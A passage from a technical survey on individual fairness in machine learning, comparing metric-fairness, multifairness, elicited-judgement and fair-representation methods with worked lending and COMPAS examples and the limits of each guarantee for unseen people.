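Rothblum and Yona therefore use a matching, which divides the sample into pairs so that nobody appears twice. The 1,000 applicants give 500 pairs, which are independent draws from the population of pairs. The share of unfair pairs in the matching then estimates the share in the population. Averaging over all 499,500 pairs would also work, but Rothblum and Yona get no faster convergence from it. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* deals with a similar problem, since measures of group fairness are not simple averages over people either. Its solution works because replacing one person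 can change such a measure only by a limited amount.

### Fair by luck

A few hundred independent pairs are enough to estimate reasonably well how fair a single rule is, if the lender fixed that rule in advance. But the lender chooses its rule after looking at the sample, often from infinitely many candidates, and may choose one that looks fair on those pairs by chance. The theorem therefore has to hold for all the candidates at once, so the number of pairs needed depends on how flexible the family of candidates is.

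Rademacher complexity measures this flexibility by how well rules in the family can match random coin tosses. A fair coin toss assigns each applicant +1 or −1, and a rule's score is the average over applicants of this value times the rule's approval probability. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value, over the tosses and the sample, of the highest score in the family.

If the family contains every possible function, some rule in it gives 1 to every head and 0 to every tail, so the complexity is 0.5 however many applicants there are. For the linear rules that Rothblum and Yona study, the complexity is at most 1/(2√m) with m applicants, or 0.005 with 10,000. A linear rule can hardly fit coin tosses, so luck can't make it look much fairer than it is.

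### A ramp instead of a jump

The fairness check doesn't automatically have low complexity just because the rules do. A pair's excess is the amount by which its difference in treatment exceeds its distance. With γ = 0.05, the check counts a pair with an excess of 0.0499 as 0 and one with an excess of 0.0501 as 1, so a tiny change in the rule can change the result for many pairs.

In their proof, Rothblum and Yona replace this 0/1 loss with a piecewise-linear one. It is 0 up to an excess of γ, rises in a straight line with slope G, and stays at 1 from γ + 1/G onwards. If G is 20, the ramp runs from 0.05 to 0.10, and a pair with an excess of 0.06 counts as 0.2. Small changes in the rule now cause small changes in the loss, and the complexity grows by a factor proportional to G. Three comparisons finish the argument:

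1. The share of pairs in the population with an excess above 0.10 is at most the average ramp loss in the population, because each such pair counts as 1.
2. The average ramp loss in the population is close to the average in the sample, because the complexity is low.
3. The average ramp loss in the sample is at most the share of sample pairs with an excess above 0.05, because all other pairs count as 0.

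So if few matched pairs exceed their distance by more than 0.05, few pairs in the population exceed theirs by more than 0.10. The general theorem covers families with Rademacher complexity r/√m, where a larger r means a more flexible family. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the family that is (α, γ)-fair on the sample is (α + ε_α, γ + ε_γ)-fair in the population, provided that the number of applicants is on the order of

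r² · ln(1/δ) / (ε_α² · ε_γ²).

Halving either error term quadruples the required sample size, and halving both multiplies it by 16. The effects multiply because a steeper ramp reduces the extra slack but makes the loss harder to estimate.

The theorem is more useful for showing this scaling than for choosing a sample size. With the constants that Rothblum and Yona give for linear rules, setting ε_α, ε_γ and δ all to 0.05 requires more than a billion applicants. These constants cover the worst case, so a real lender would probably need far fewer applicants, but it would still have to check the finished rule on people it had not used for training.

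### The training problem

The linear rules have the form h(x) = (1 + w · x)/2, where x is the applicant's feature vector, scaled to length at most 1, and w is a vector of weights, also of length at most 1. The product w · x lies between −1 and 1, so h(x) lies between 0 and 1.

Ideally, the lender would minimise its error while limiting the share of unfair matched pairs to α. The trouble is that a mixture of two acceptable rules may be unacceptable. If two rules each treat 1% of pairs very unfairly, but not the same pairs, a rule halfway between them can be unfair to 2%. The set of acceptable rules is therefore not convex, and Rothblum and Yona know of no efficient way to search it. They limit the average excess instead:

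- Minimise the average of |h(x) − y| over the training applicants, where y is 1 for those who repaid and 0 for those who didn't.
- Keep the average of max(0, |h(x) − h(x′)| − d(x, x′)) over the matched pairs at or below τ.

This problem is convex, and standard methods solve it in polynomial time. The limit τ should be α · γ, because if more than a share α of the pairs had an excess above γ, those pairs alone would push the average above α · γ. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, τ is 0.0005.

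Limiting the average excess is much stricter than the definition requires. A rule that gives 1% of pairs an excess of 0.6 and is fair to all the others satisfies the definition, but its average excess is 0.006, twelve times the limit. The method is therefore only a relaxed PACF learner. Its accuracy is guaranteed relative to rules in which at most a share αγ − σ of pairs have an excess above σ, for any σ below αγ. With σ = 0.0001, at most 0.04% of pairs can have an excess above a hundredth of a percentage point, which is close to perfect fairness.

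Linear rules also change slowly. An employer who wants to hire candidates above some quality threshold might prefer a logistic rule, an S-shaped curve of the form

h(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4ℓ w·x)),

where ℓ sets the steepness. As w · x goes from −0.1 to 0.1, a linear rule raises the probability from 0.45 to 0.55. A logistic rule with ℓ = 5 raises it from 0.12 to 0.88.

The S-shape makes the fairness constraint non-convex again. Rothblum and Yona deal with this by converting each feature list into an infinite list of derived features, on which a linear function can closely approximate any logistic rule with steepness at most L. The kernel trick lets them solve this linear problem without writing the list out. The sample size and running time are polynomial for a fixed L but grow exponentially with L, so doubling L roughly squares the main factor in the bound.

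### Which distances the lender needs

Rothblum and Yona assume that the lender knows the whole metric. The lender could instead use an estimated metric, such as the matrix that Olson and colleagues fit to triplet answers, but errors in the metric would then add to the rule's errors. For example, if a learned metric of Ilvento's kind overstates distances by 0.1 or more for at most 5% of random pairs, a rule that is (0.01, 0.05)-fair under that metric is (0.06, 0.15)-fair under the true one.

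But the training problem uses only the distances within matched pairs, and the generalisation theorem makes no assumption about the metric's form. A panel that accurately judged 5,000 random pairs could therefore supply all the distances the lender needs to train on 10,000 applicants. This is consistent with the impossibility of guaranteeing fairness to Clara whatever her distances turn out to be, because the theorem's guarantee covers only most random pairs, and hers may be among the exceptions.

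### A group of half a per cent

Suppose a group makes up 0.5% of the population, and the rule treats its members unfairly relative to everybody else. A random pair has one member and one non-member with probability

2 × 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.00995.

These pairs make up 0.995% of all pairs, so a rule that is fair on all other pairs satisfies the definition with α = 0.01. A lender with a million applicants a year could mistreat all 5,000 members of the group and truthfully call its rule approximately metric-fair.

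Rothblum and Yona accept that their definition protects neither individuals nor small groups, but they reply that it protects every group well above a share α of the population, including groups that nobody thought of in advance. If α₁ · α₂ is at least α, then at most a share α₁ of people can be treated unfairly relative to more than a share α₂ of the population. Otherwise a random pair would be treated unfairly with probability above α₁ · α₂, and so above α. With α = 0.01, at most 2% of people are treated unfairly relative to more than half of the population, and at most 10% relative to more than a tenth of it.

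The lender therefore cannot mistreat a group of 5% relative to everyone else. A group has less protection if its members lose out only to the people most like them, because random pairs are rarely similar and such unfairness adds little to the fraction of unfair pairs, which α limits.

The training problem protects small groups better than the definition does. If the average excess between the 0.5% group and everyone else were 0.6, the average over all pairs would be about 0.006, far above the limit of 0.0005. Under that limit, an average excess of 0.6 could affect at most 0.083% of pairs, which corresponds to a group of about 0.04%. This protection extends to the population only if the sample is large enough to estimate such small averages.

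### Metric multifairness

Panels have difficulty giving accurate distances, and their random errors don't cancel in the training problem above. Suppose two applicants are 0.3 apart and the rule's probabilities for them differ by exactly 0.3. If the panel answers 0.2 half of the time and 0.4 the other half, the measured excess is 0.1 or 0 respectively, so it averages 0.05 even though the true excess is 0.

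Kim and colleagues avoid this by requiring fairness on average over chosen sets of pairs. They call such a set a comparison. One comparison might contain every pair made up of one applicant under 30 and one over 60 with the same income. A rule f satisfies metric multifairness if, for every comparison S in a collection C,

average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ.

Training uses only the average of the sampled distances, so each one can be noisy as long as it is correct on average. The metric can have any form, and the lender never has to learn it.

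A rule can meet a condition on averages and still treat some pairs unfairly. Suppose half of the pairs in a comparison are at distance 0 and half are at distance 0.4. A rule could treat the pairs at distance 0 differently by 0.4 and treat the others alike. It would pass with τ = 0 because the average distance and the average difference in treatment are both 0.2. The guarantee is strong only for comparisons in which almost all pairs are close. If the average distance in a comparison is 0.01 and τ is 0.01, the average difference in treatment is at most 0.02, so at least 80% of the pairs are treated differently by no more than 0.1.

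Broad comparisons between protected groups are not enough. Kim and colleagues describe two groups, P and Q, where P has better credit overall. Because the average distance between the groups is large, a lender could satisfy a broad comparison while ranking everyone in P above everyone in Q, even unqualified members of P above qualified members of Q. Comparing the qualified members of both groups would catch this. Nobody knows beforehand which comparisons matter, so Kim and colleagues suggest comparing a rich collection of sets, such as all those that a few yes/no features or a short decision tree can define.

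Their training algorithm, switching subgradient descent, works on linear rules and repeats a simple choice:

1. Estimate for each comparison how far the average difference in treatment exceeds the average distance.
2. If some comparison exceeds it by more than 4τ/5, adjust the weights slightly to reduce that excess.
3. If none does, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the prediction loss.
4. After a set number of rounds, output the average of the weights from all rounds that found no violation.

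A subgradient generalises the slope to functions with kinks, such as the absolute value. Each constraint is convex, so averaging the weights of acceptable rules gives another acceptable rule. The estimates may be off by τ/5, which brings the total to τ.

### The cost of a richer collection

If every comparison contains at least a share q of the sampled pairs, the algorithm needs on the order of

ln(|C|/δ) / (q · τ²)

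sampled distances, where |C| is the number of comparisons. Take a million comparisons and δ = 0.05. With q = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, this comes to about 17,000 distances, leaving out constants and smaller factors, and a panel that judges a hundred pairs a day would need 168 working days. With q = 0.01 and τ = 0.05 it comes to about 670,000, or 27 years. Small groups and tight tolerances are expensive, but the number of comparisons matters much less. A thousand comparisons would still take about 60% as many distances as a million.

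Computing time is a bigger problem. The number of rounds doesn't depend on the size of the collection, but each round searches the whole collection for a violation, so the running time grows roughly in proportion to its size. Kim and colleagues show how to speed up the search if the collection has an efficient agnostic learner, an algorithm that finds nearly the best fit in a class without assuming that any member fits perfectly. Their method labels each pair with its current excess and uses the learner to look for the comparison that best predicts the labels.

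Agnostic learning is hard in general. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, the running time must grow as a power of |C| for some collections. Heuristics have worked well for linear classes in related research, but Kim and colleagues report no experiments.

A lender that satisfies metric multifairness can still mistreat a large group if no comparison in the collection singles out that group. Approximate metric-fairness covers large groups without such a collection, but it requires accurate distances between applicants.

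### Training on judged pairs

*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) replaces distances with judgements about pairs of people. Judges see two people, A and B, and choose one of four answers: treat them alike, treat A at least as well as B, treat B at least as well as A, or no constraint. A metric cannot express the second and third answers, because a distance is the same in both directions. The method allows judges to contradict one another, and their answers don't have to satisfy the triangle inequality.

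Training minimises classification error subject to these answers, with two settings to relax them. The slack γ permits a small difference on every pair. The budget η limits the average excess beyond γ, with each pair weighted by the share of judges who asked for the constraint. Suppose half of the judges want Ben treated at least as well as Ann. If the rule gives Ann a probability of 0.9 and Ben 0.4, and γ = 0.1, the excess is 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the pair contributes half of that, 0.2, to the total before averaging. If η is 0, the rule must respect every answer to within γ. A larger η lets the algorithm violate the answers that most reduce accuracy.

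In each round, the algorithm raises the penalties on pairs that the current rule treats unfairly, then trains an ordinary yes/no classifier that takes the penalties into account. The final rule picks one of the classifiers from all the rounds at random, so an applicant's approval probability is the share of classifiers that approve her. Any good method for ordinary classification can train the classifiers, and enforcing fairness adds only a polynomial number of calls to it.

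Jung and colleagues prove that the average excess on randomly chosen judged pairs is close to the population average for every mixture of classifiers at once. A mixture can contain thousands of classifiers, so they replace it with a small random selection from it that gives nearly the same probabilities. They then count how many such selections can behave differently on the sample.

The required sample size depends on the family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of people for whom its classifiers can produce every pattern of yes and no. It also grows roughly with the inverse fourth power of the error. For a VC dimension of 10 and an error of at most 0.1, the formula gives more than six billion people and about 170 million judged pairs. Like Rothblum and Yona's theorem, the proof establishes that fairness generalises with a large enough sample, but gives little idea of how large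 the sample must be in practice.

### What judges asked for

Jung and colleagues tried their method with 43 undergraduates and data on 5,829 defendants from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Each student saw 50 random pairs of records, without the outcomes, and said whether the two defendants should be treated equally. The algorithm then trained a separate rule for each student.

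Enforcing the students' views of fairness reduced accuracy by widely varying amounts. For some students, it reduced accuracy at least as much as mixing the best classifier with random guesses. For others, unfairness fell substantially with very little loss of accuracy. The number of constraints explained part of this variation, with a correlation of 0.69 with error. But among students who chose about 16 constraints, the error rate still varied by nearly eight percentage points.

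The 43 students supplied 1,432 constraints in total. The most accurate rule violated them by only about 0.25 on average, which Jung and colleagues take to mean that about a quarter of the constraints account for all the violation. This is right if the rule makes yes/no decisions without randomness, because it then either satisfies a constraint or violates it by exactly 1.

A lender can't use the study to judge whether fairness carries over to new people, because all the results come from the training data. The students also had no stake in the decisions. Jung and colleagues present the study as a template for work with people who do have a stake, such as inmates.

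### Fair scores and unchanged decisions

*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026), again using COMPAS data, separates the question of which people should be treated alike from the question of how alike their treatment must be. Ten annotators judged similarity for 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of Caucasian defendants. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.549 and 0.512 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another 60 people then judged whether particular gaps between risk scores were acceptable for similar defendants. The median gap at which a respondent's acceptance fell to 50% was 0.039 in the Black panel and 0.063 in the white panel, though Shah does not treat these medians alone as proof of a difference between the populations.

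Training with these two tolerances instead of 0.10 for both groups reduced the violation rate from 22.1% to 3.4% and accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%. Shah had fitted the annotators' judgements on different features from those used in this comparison, so the result is better evidence of the effect of a tighter tolerance than of compliance with the annotators' views.

Shah also tested a much easier way to comply: moving every score nine tenths of the way towards 0.5. This removed all observed violations, but it didn't change any yes/no decisions made with a cut-off at 0.5, so accuracy stayed the same. Ann's 0.9 and Ben's 0.4 would become 0.54 and 0.49, but a lender with that cut-off would still approve Ann and reject Ben every time, even though their scores are now almost equal.

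This problem affects every method here that constrains probabilities, because the guarantee protects a new applicant only if the lender makes its decisions at random with those probabilities. A regulator that checks the scores but not how the lender uses them could approve a rule that is as unfair as before. Measures of score quality do reveal the trick. The Brier loss, the average squared gap between score and outcome, rose from 0.211 to 0.244, close to the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would give.

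### Equal error rates over many decisions

People often face many automated decisions of the same kind. An internet user sees thousands of targeted advertisements, and a pupil in New York applies to several schools through one central system. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, use this repetition to define fairness without a metric or judgements of similarity. They assume that tasks, like people, are random draws from a distribution. A person's error rate is the expected share of tasks on which the system decides wrongly about her. The system is fair if all but a share β of people have error rates within a tolerance t of some common value.

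The algorithm gives each training individual a weight and, in each round, adjusts the weights of those whose error rates are too far from the common value. It saves the weights from every round so that it can handle tasks it has never seen. For a new task, it needs the correct answers for the training individuals, then trains one classifier with each saved set of weights and mixes the results.

The guarantee covers both new people and new tasks. With enough data, all but a share 2β of new people have error rates within 6t of the common value. If t is 0.05, two of these people could have error rates 0.6 apart. The required number of people grows in proportion to the number of tasks, since each task needs its own classifier, which adds another chance to overfit. The required number of tasks grows with the inverse fourth power of both t and the permitted accuracy loss. If both are 0.05, that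 is over 25 billion tasks before logarithmic factors.

Kearns and colleagues call their bounds vacuous for the data they used, but the method did better than the bounds suggest. They treated 200 American neighbourhoods as the individuals and 50 census variables as the tasks, then tested on 200 new neighbourhoods and 25 new variables. Error and unfairness were both higher than in training, but the settings kept the same order, so a user could choose a trade-off on the training data and expect a similar one on new data.

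This is one of the few direct tests of fairness on new individuals among these methods, but it uses a different definition of fairness. Equal error rates over many tasks don't require equal treatment on any one of them. The same lender can give two identical borrowers opposite answers, as long as their error rates even out across other tasks. A guarantee about average error doesn't help someone who applies for only one mortgage. The definition also treats the recorded answers as correct, so if past discrimination shaped them, an accurate system reproduces it.

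The table compares what each method requires with what it promises people who were not in the training data, assuming that they come from the same population:

| Method | Information needed | Promise for new people | Who can still lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate metric-fairness | Accurate distances, at least for the matched pairs | All but a small share of random pairs meet the Lipschitz condition with a little slack | Individuals, small groups, and people treated worse than their few closest matches |
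| Metric multifairness | Noisy distances for random pairs, and a collection of comparisons | In every listed comparison, the average difference in treatment is at most the average distance plus a tolerance | Groups that no comparison picks out, and unfair pairs that the average hides |
| Elicited pair constraints | Judges' answers about random pairs | The average violation of the judges' wishes stays small | People in the pairs that the algorithm sacrifices, and anyone the judges misjudge |
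| Average individual fairness | Correct answers for the same people on many tasks | Almost everyone has a similar error rate across tasks | Anyone who faces a single important decision |

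## Learning fair representations that apply to unseen people

A fair decision rule covers only one decision. If a lender's marketing team, its insurance arm and an outside debt collector all want to use the same files, each needs its own rule, and someone has to check each rule. Fair representation learning instead changes the data before it is shared. A trusted party builds an encoder, a function that turns a person's features into a new list of numbers called the representation, and shares only those numbers. Ideally, the representation keeps the information the decisions need and removes information that should not affect them.

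The encoder is a function of the features, so it can be computed for anyone who fills in the application form. This solves the first problem with a fixed table, which has no decision for a new applicant. Whether the decision about that applicant is also fair depends on how the encoder represents similar people and how the lender uses those representations.

### Prototypes

Zemel and colleagues describe each person by their resemblance to a few prototypes. A prototype is an invented applicant, a point in the same feature space as the real ones, and training decides where to put it. With K prototypes v₁ to v_K, the encoder assigns person x to prototype k with probability

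P(k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ)).

This formula, the softmax, turns distances into probabilities that add up to 1, and the nearest prototype gets the highest probability. The distance is a weighted sum of squared differences, Σ αᵢ (xᵢ − v_{k,i})², where αᵢ is the learned weight of feature i. Each prototype has its own approval probability w_k, and a person's approval probability is the average of these, weighted by the person's softmax probabilities.

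Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- The parity loss compares the protected group with everyone else. For each prototype it takes the gap between the two groups' average assignment probabilities, and it adds up the gaps.
- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between a person's features and the mixture of prototypes that stands in for them.
- The prediction loss grows as the approval probability moves away from the recorded outcome.

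No term in the training objective directly compares two similar people. Zemel and colleagues expect individual fairness to follow from using the same formula for everyone in a group, because the formula gives people with nearly the same features nearly the same representation.

The parity loss leads to equal approval rates in their model. If both groups have an average probability of 0.6 for a prototype with w = 0.9 and 0.4 for one with w = 0.2, both have an approval rate of 62%. But this equality holds for average predictions and can fail when a lender applies a cutoff. Suppose every member of one group has a probability of 0.6 for the first prototype, while half of the other group has 0.2 and half has 1. The group averages are still equal, but a lender that approves everyone with a predicted approval probability above 0.5 accepts all of the first group and half of the second.

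### A newcomer between two prototypes

Fay is a new applicant with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.4, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first prototype has an income of 1, no debt and an approval probability of 0.9. The second has no income, a debt of 1 and an approval probability of 0.2. If both features have weight 1, Fay's distance is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20 from the first prototype and 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00 from the second. The encoder therefore assigns her to the first with probability

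e^(−0.2) / (e^(−0.2) + e^(−1)) = 0.819 / (0.819 + 0.368) = 0.69,

and her approval probability is 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.68. The calculation needs no panel and no other applicant's file.

The learned weights considerably affect Fay's probabilities. With a weight of 4 on income, her distances to the two prototypes become 0.32 and 2.92. Her probability for the first prototype then rises to 0.93, and her approval probability rises to 0.85.

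In the full model, the protected group has its own set of weights, so the encoder can weigh the same features differently for each group. Zemel and colleagues give the example of two communities, one where high grades in economics predict success at university and one where excellence in sports does. But if income has weight 4 in Fay's group and 1 outside it, Fay gets 0.85 and an outsider with an identical file gets 0.68. That gap might be allowed under a metric that accounts for differences between the communities, but not under one that puts the two applicants at distance 0.

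### The consistency score

Nobody had supplied expert distances for the datasets in these experiments, so Zemel and colleagues measured individual fairness by comparing each person's prediction with those of the k people nearest to them in the original features. Their consistency score is meant to be 1 when neighbours always get the same prediction. As printed, the formula subtracts the sum of the neighbours' predictions from the person's own, so with ten neighbours and a rule that approves everybody it would give 0.1. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *iFair*, correct this and use

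consistency = 1 − the average of |ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ| over all people i and their k nearest neighbours j,

where ŷ is the prediction.

The score treats people with close recorded features as similar, but an expert metric might not. A rule that gives everyone the same decision also scores a perfect 1, so a high score means little unless the accuracy is reported with it.

The 2013 experiments used three datasets: 1,000 German bank customers with good or bad credit, 45,222 American adults with incomes above or below $50,000, and 147,473 patients who did or did not spend time in hospital the following year. The protected attribute was gender for the income data and age for the other two. On people outside the training data, the prototype model had a smaller gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions than three alternatives, including ordinary logistic regression, and kept fairly high accuracy.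 It also had the best consistency on all three datasets. Neighbours for the consistency score came from the full dataset, so test people were compared with training people as well as with each other.

### Keeping distances between people

iFair drops the parity and prediction losses and works on distances between people. It still uses prototypes, but a person's representation is now the mixture of prototypes itself, a list as long as the original one. Write φ(x) for this representation and x* for the person's features without protected attributes such as gender. Lahoti and colleagues call the encoder individually fair if, for every pair,

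|d(φ(x), φ(y)) − d(x*, y*)| ≤ ε.

Two people with the same qualifications should end up at most ε apart, whatever their gender. Training minimises

λ Σ (xᵢ − φ(xᵢ))² + μ Σ (d(φ(xᵢ), φ(xⱼ)) − d(xᵢ*, xⱼ*))²,

where the first sum runs over people and the second over pairs. The second sum penalises a distance that shrinks as much as one that grows, although only growth threatens fairness.

The motivating example comes from Xing, a German job portal. For the query "Brand Strategist", a man with a work experience score of 139 and an education score of 25 ranked fifth, while a woman with scores of 123 and 56 ranked thirtieth. The top ten still passed a statistical test for gender balance.

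A proxy such as postcode counts in full here because it is not on the list of protected attributes. Lahoti and colleagues say that one should ideally consider strong correlations like this too, but specifications usually leave them out.

They split each dataset at random into three parts for training, choosing settings and testing, and trained a logistic regression on the representations. The table shows AUC and consistency for three classification tasks. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The results are for the settings with the best balance of the two measures, and the iFair column is for the version that starts with almost no weight on protected attributes.

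| Data | Measure | Original features | 2013 prototype model | iFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | AUC | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| | Consistency | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Census income | AUC | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| | Consistency | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| German credit | AUC | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| | Consistency | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Lahoti and colleagues conclude that iFair is significantly fairer to individuals than the 2013 model and at least as useful. The German credit data support the claim about fairness. On the census data, iFair gains 0.01 in consistency and loses 0.11 in AUC, which looks like a bad trade. When they chose the settings for consistency alone, the 2013 model scored a perfect 1.00 for consistency on the census data, but its AUC was 0.51, and its accuracy of 76% was about what predicting a low income for everyone would give.

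iFair can also handle rankings, which the 2013 model cannot. On the Xing data it raised consistency from 0.93 to 1.00. The price was that about one pair of candidates in five ended up in the opposite order from the one their qualifications and profile views implied.

### Learning from judged pairs

Both encoders base similarity on the features. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) instead bases it on judges' decisions about which pairs of applicants, from some of the training data, are equally deserving. Each of these pairs is linked in a fairness graph, which may be sparse. A second graph links each person to their nearest neighbours in the features, excluding protected attributes.

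The representation of x is z = Vᵀx, where V is a matrix, so each new number is a weighted sum of the old features. Training looks for the matrix that minimises

(1 − γ) Σ wᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + γ Σ fᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖².

The weight wᵢⱼ is positive for neighbours in the features, and fᵢⱼ is 1 for pairs that the judges linked and 0 otherwise. Petersen and colleagues use the same kind of penalty to smooth a model's outputs over a graph, but here it applies to the representation. Without a further condition, giving everyone the same representation would be optimal, so the columns of V must have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. A standard eigenvector calculation then finds the optimum.

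A small example shows how one judgement reaches people the judges never saw. Suppose a university's files record a test score and whether the applicant had paid coaching, written as 1 or 0. The judges say that a score of 0.8 with coaching deserves the same as 0.7 without. If γ is 1 and the representation is a single number, the solution is proportional to

score − 0.1 × coaching,

which is 0.7 for both. A new applicant with a score of 0.9 and coaching now gets the same value as one with 0.8 and none. Like a Mahalanobis metric, this formula can't allow for coaching that matters less near the top of the scale. Lahoti and colleagues describe a curved version of the method but did not test it.

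When judges find it hard to compare people from very different groups, the method ranks each group separately and links people in the same band, such as the top tenth of each. This relies on the debatable assumption that people with the same rank are equally deserving, even if the groups differ in actual risk.

### Do judgements carry over to new people?

Lahoti and colleagues kept the test data out of the fairness graph and used judgements about it only for scoring. Their consistency score here compares predictions across linked pairs of test cases, so it directly measures whether the judges' view of similarity extends to people outside the training data. This score rose on all three datasets as they raised γ to give the judgements more influence.

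The first dataset was synthetic, with 600 applicants for training and 400 for testing. With 600 of the 360,000 possible comparisons, consistency was already 90% and AUC was 95%. A panel judging 100 pairs a day would need six days to make those 600 comparisons.

The second covered 1,993 American communities, and the task was to predict which were violent. Current and past residents had rated about 1,500 of them for safety on a public website, and communities with equal ratings were linked. Consistency on the test communities was 68% with all the training ratings and 59% with a tenth of them. No other method in the comparison improved on the original features by this measure, even though Lahoti and colleagues gave those methods the same ratings as extra training data. But at 68%, the predictions for two equally rated communities still differed by 0.32 on average. AUC and consistency among communities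 with similar features fell, because the residents' ratings often disagreed with the crime records.

On the third dataset, COMPAS, the method did about as well on individual fairness as the methods it was compared with. It was clearly better at equalising error rates and positive predictions between racial groups, as expected, since the links joined people of equal rank in different groups.

This is better evidence about new people than most methods have, including FairExpand, but no human compared two people in any of the three cases. The synthetic judgements came from a pair of statistical models, the residents rated places, and the ranking of defendants came from a commercial risk score.

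### New tasks

Researchers also say that a representation "transfers" when it works for a task it was not trained on. A representation can apply well to new people and still be useless for a new task.

In one test, Zemel and colleagues trained their encoder on the income data with age removed, then used the assignment probabilities to predict age. Compared with predicting age from the original features, this reduced accuracy by less than 7% and the gap between men and women by more than 97%.

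*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager et al., 2018) describes an encoder trained together with an adversary, a second network trained to predict the protected group from the representation. The encoder is trained to make that prediction fail while still allowing a third network to reconstruct the original data. Without the reconstruction, the adversary would push the encoder to erase everything irrelevant to the original task.

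Their data cover more than 60,000 patients, and the protected attribute is being over or under 70. The original task was to predict a measure of the risk of death. The new tasks were to predict insurance claims for ten medical conditions, using patients the encoder had not seen in training. Unfairness means the gap between the age groups in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates. Averaged over the ten tasks, it was 0.26 for models trained on the original data and 0.16 for models trained on the representations. On seven of the ten tasks, the adversarial method was the fairest of the five methods they compared. Unfairness averaged 0.23 with representations from a network that had an ordinary fairness penalty on the original task, hardly better than the 0.24 with no penalty at all.

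Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* that most research in the field is wrong to test representations only on the task used in training. On that task, a single yes/no answer can replace the whole representation without changing its measured accuracy or fairness. An encoder that outputs only this answer could therefore score very well but would be useless to the lender's other teams.

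One benchmark has four new tasks for a census dataset and four for a health dataset, ranging from tasks closely related to the training task to tasks almost unrelated to it. The leading methods all did reasonably well on the closely related tasks and worse on the others. Some representations led to more unfairness than models trained with no regard for fairness. Methods that relied mainly on preserving the data, and less on one task's labels, transferred better on average and often beat methods that had seemed better on the original task.

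That finding favours iFair's approach, which uses no task labels, but it doesn't show that iFair's representations are fair to individuals. Pouget and colleagues and Madras and colleagues both measure differences between groups. A representation could pass all their tests while the models trained on it treated two nearly identical applicants differently. The evidence on individuals comes mostly from the inventors of each method, who measure similarity in different ways, so we can't use it to rank the methods.

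### New data users

The last kind of transfer is to an organisation that the trusted party doesn't control. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2018) divides the work among three parties. In lending, a credit bureau could prepare the data, a bank could make the decisions and a government authority could oversee them. The bank sees only the cleaned data, and the authority wants a guarantee that holds however the bank uses it.

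Such a guarantee exists for group fairness. Suppose a bank approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other. Anyone could guess an applicant's group from the bank's decision by choosing the first group after an approval and the second after a rejection. The guess would be wrong for 40% of the first group and 50% of the second, an average of 45%. In general, the gap in approval rates equals 1 minus twice this average error. So if the best possible guess from the cleaned data has an average error of 45%, no bank that uses only those data can have a gap above ten percentage points.

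Madras and colleagues prove a similar bound, with the adversary's score as the limit. Both results refer to the best possible predictor, which a trained network may not match. Testing with one weak classifier proves very little, and McNamara and colleagues point out that a bank may have an incentive to choose a weak one to make the representation look fair.

Their result for individual fairness is much narrower. Suppose a rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition on the original data, and cleaning moves all but a share δ of people by at most ε under the metric. If the bank applies the rule to the cleaned data, then for all but a share 2δ of random pairs, the two approval probabilities differ by at most the pair's distance plus 2ε. With δ = 0.03 and ε = 0.05, the difference is at most the distance plus ten percentage points for at least 94% of pairs, which is again approximate metric-fairness.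 The extra 2ε has the same source as the error from copying the nearest applicant.

But banks train their own rules, which the theorem doesn't cover. In McNamara and colleagues' experiments with income and reoffending data, the two kinds of fairness also conflicted. As the encoder hid the protected group more, it moved more people by a large amount.

### Steep rules on fair representations

Mukherjee and colleagues raise the main objection to learning individually fair representations. They write that the approach works well on some tasks but lacks a theoretical guarantee that a model trained on the representations will be individually fair.

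Two numbers determine whether it is. The first is the encoder's stretch K, the largest factor by which it increases any distance. The second is the slope L of the rule that the bank applies to the representation, meaning the largest difference in approval probability per unit of distance there. For any two people x and y,

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ L · K · d(x, y).

If K times L is at most 1, the combined rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every pair. A bank that wants accuracy has no reason to keep L small.

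Suppose two nearly identical applicants have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 for the first prototype. If the bank applies a logistic rule centred on 0.505 with a coefficient of 200 to that number, their approval probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. A rule with a slope of at most 1 would keep their approval probabilities within one percentage point of each other. A cut-off at 0.505 would reject the first applicant and approve the second.

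The prototype model's own decisions can be steep as well. With two prototypes and the same weight α on every feature, the approval probability changes by at most

½ · α · (w₁ − w₂) · ‖v₁ − v₂‖

per unit of ordinary distance between feature lists, if w₁ is the larger of the two approval probabilities. For Fay's prototypes and α = 1, that is about 0.49, and the rule is fair under that distance. With α = 10 it is 4.9. Nothing in the three losses puts a ceiling on α.

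iFair's definition of fairness has a weakness of its own. Even if every pair met it, two people at distance 0 could be ε apart in the representation, and a rule with slope L could treat them differently by as much as L · ε. With ε = 0.02, that is two percentage points for a slope of 1 and the whole range from 0 to 1 for a slope of 50. An exact match in the representation would protect them against any rule, however steep. A near match protects them only against gentle ones. The version of iFair in the table starts the weights of protected attributes near 0 to leave room for the numerical calculation, so it tends to produce near matches.

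### What a limit on the slope achieves

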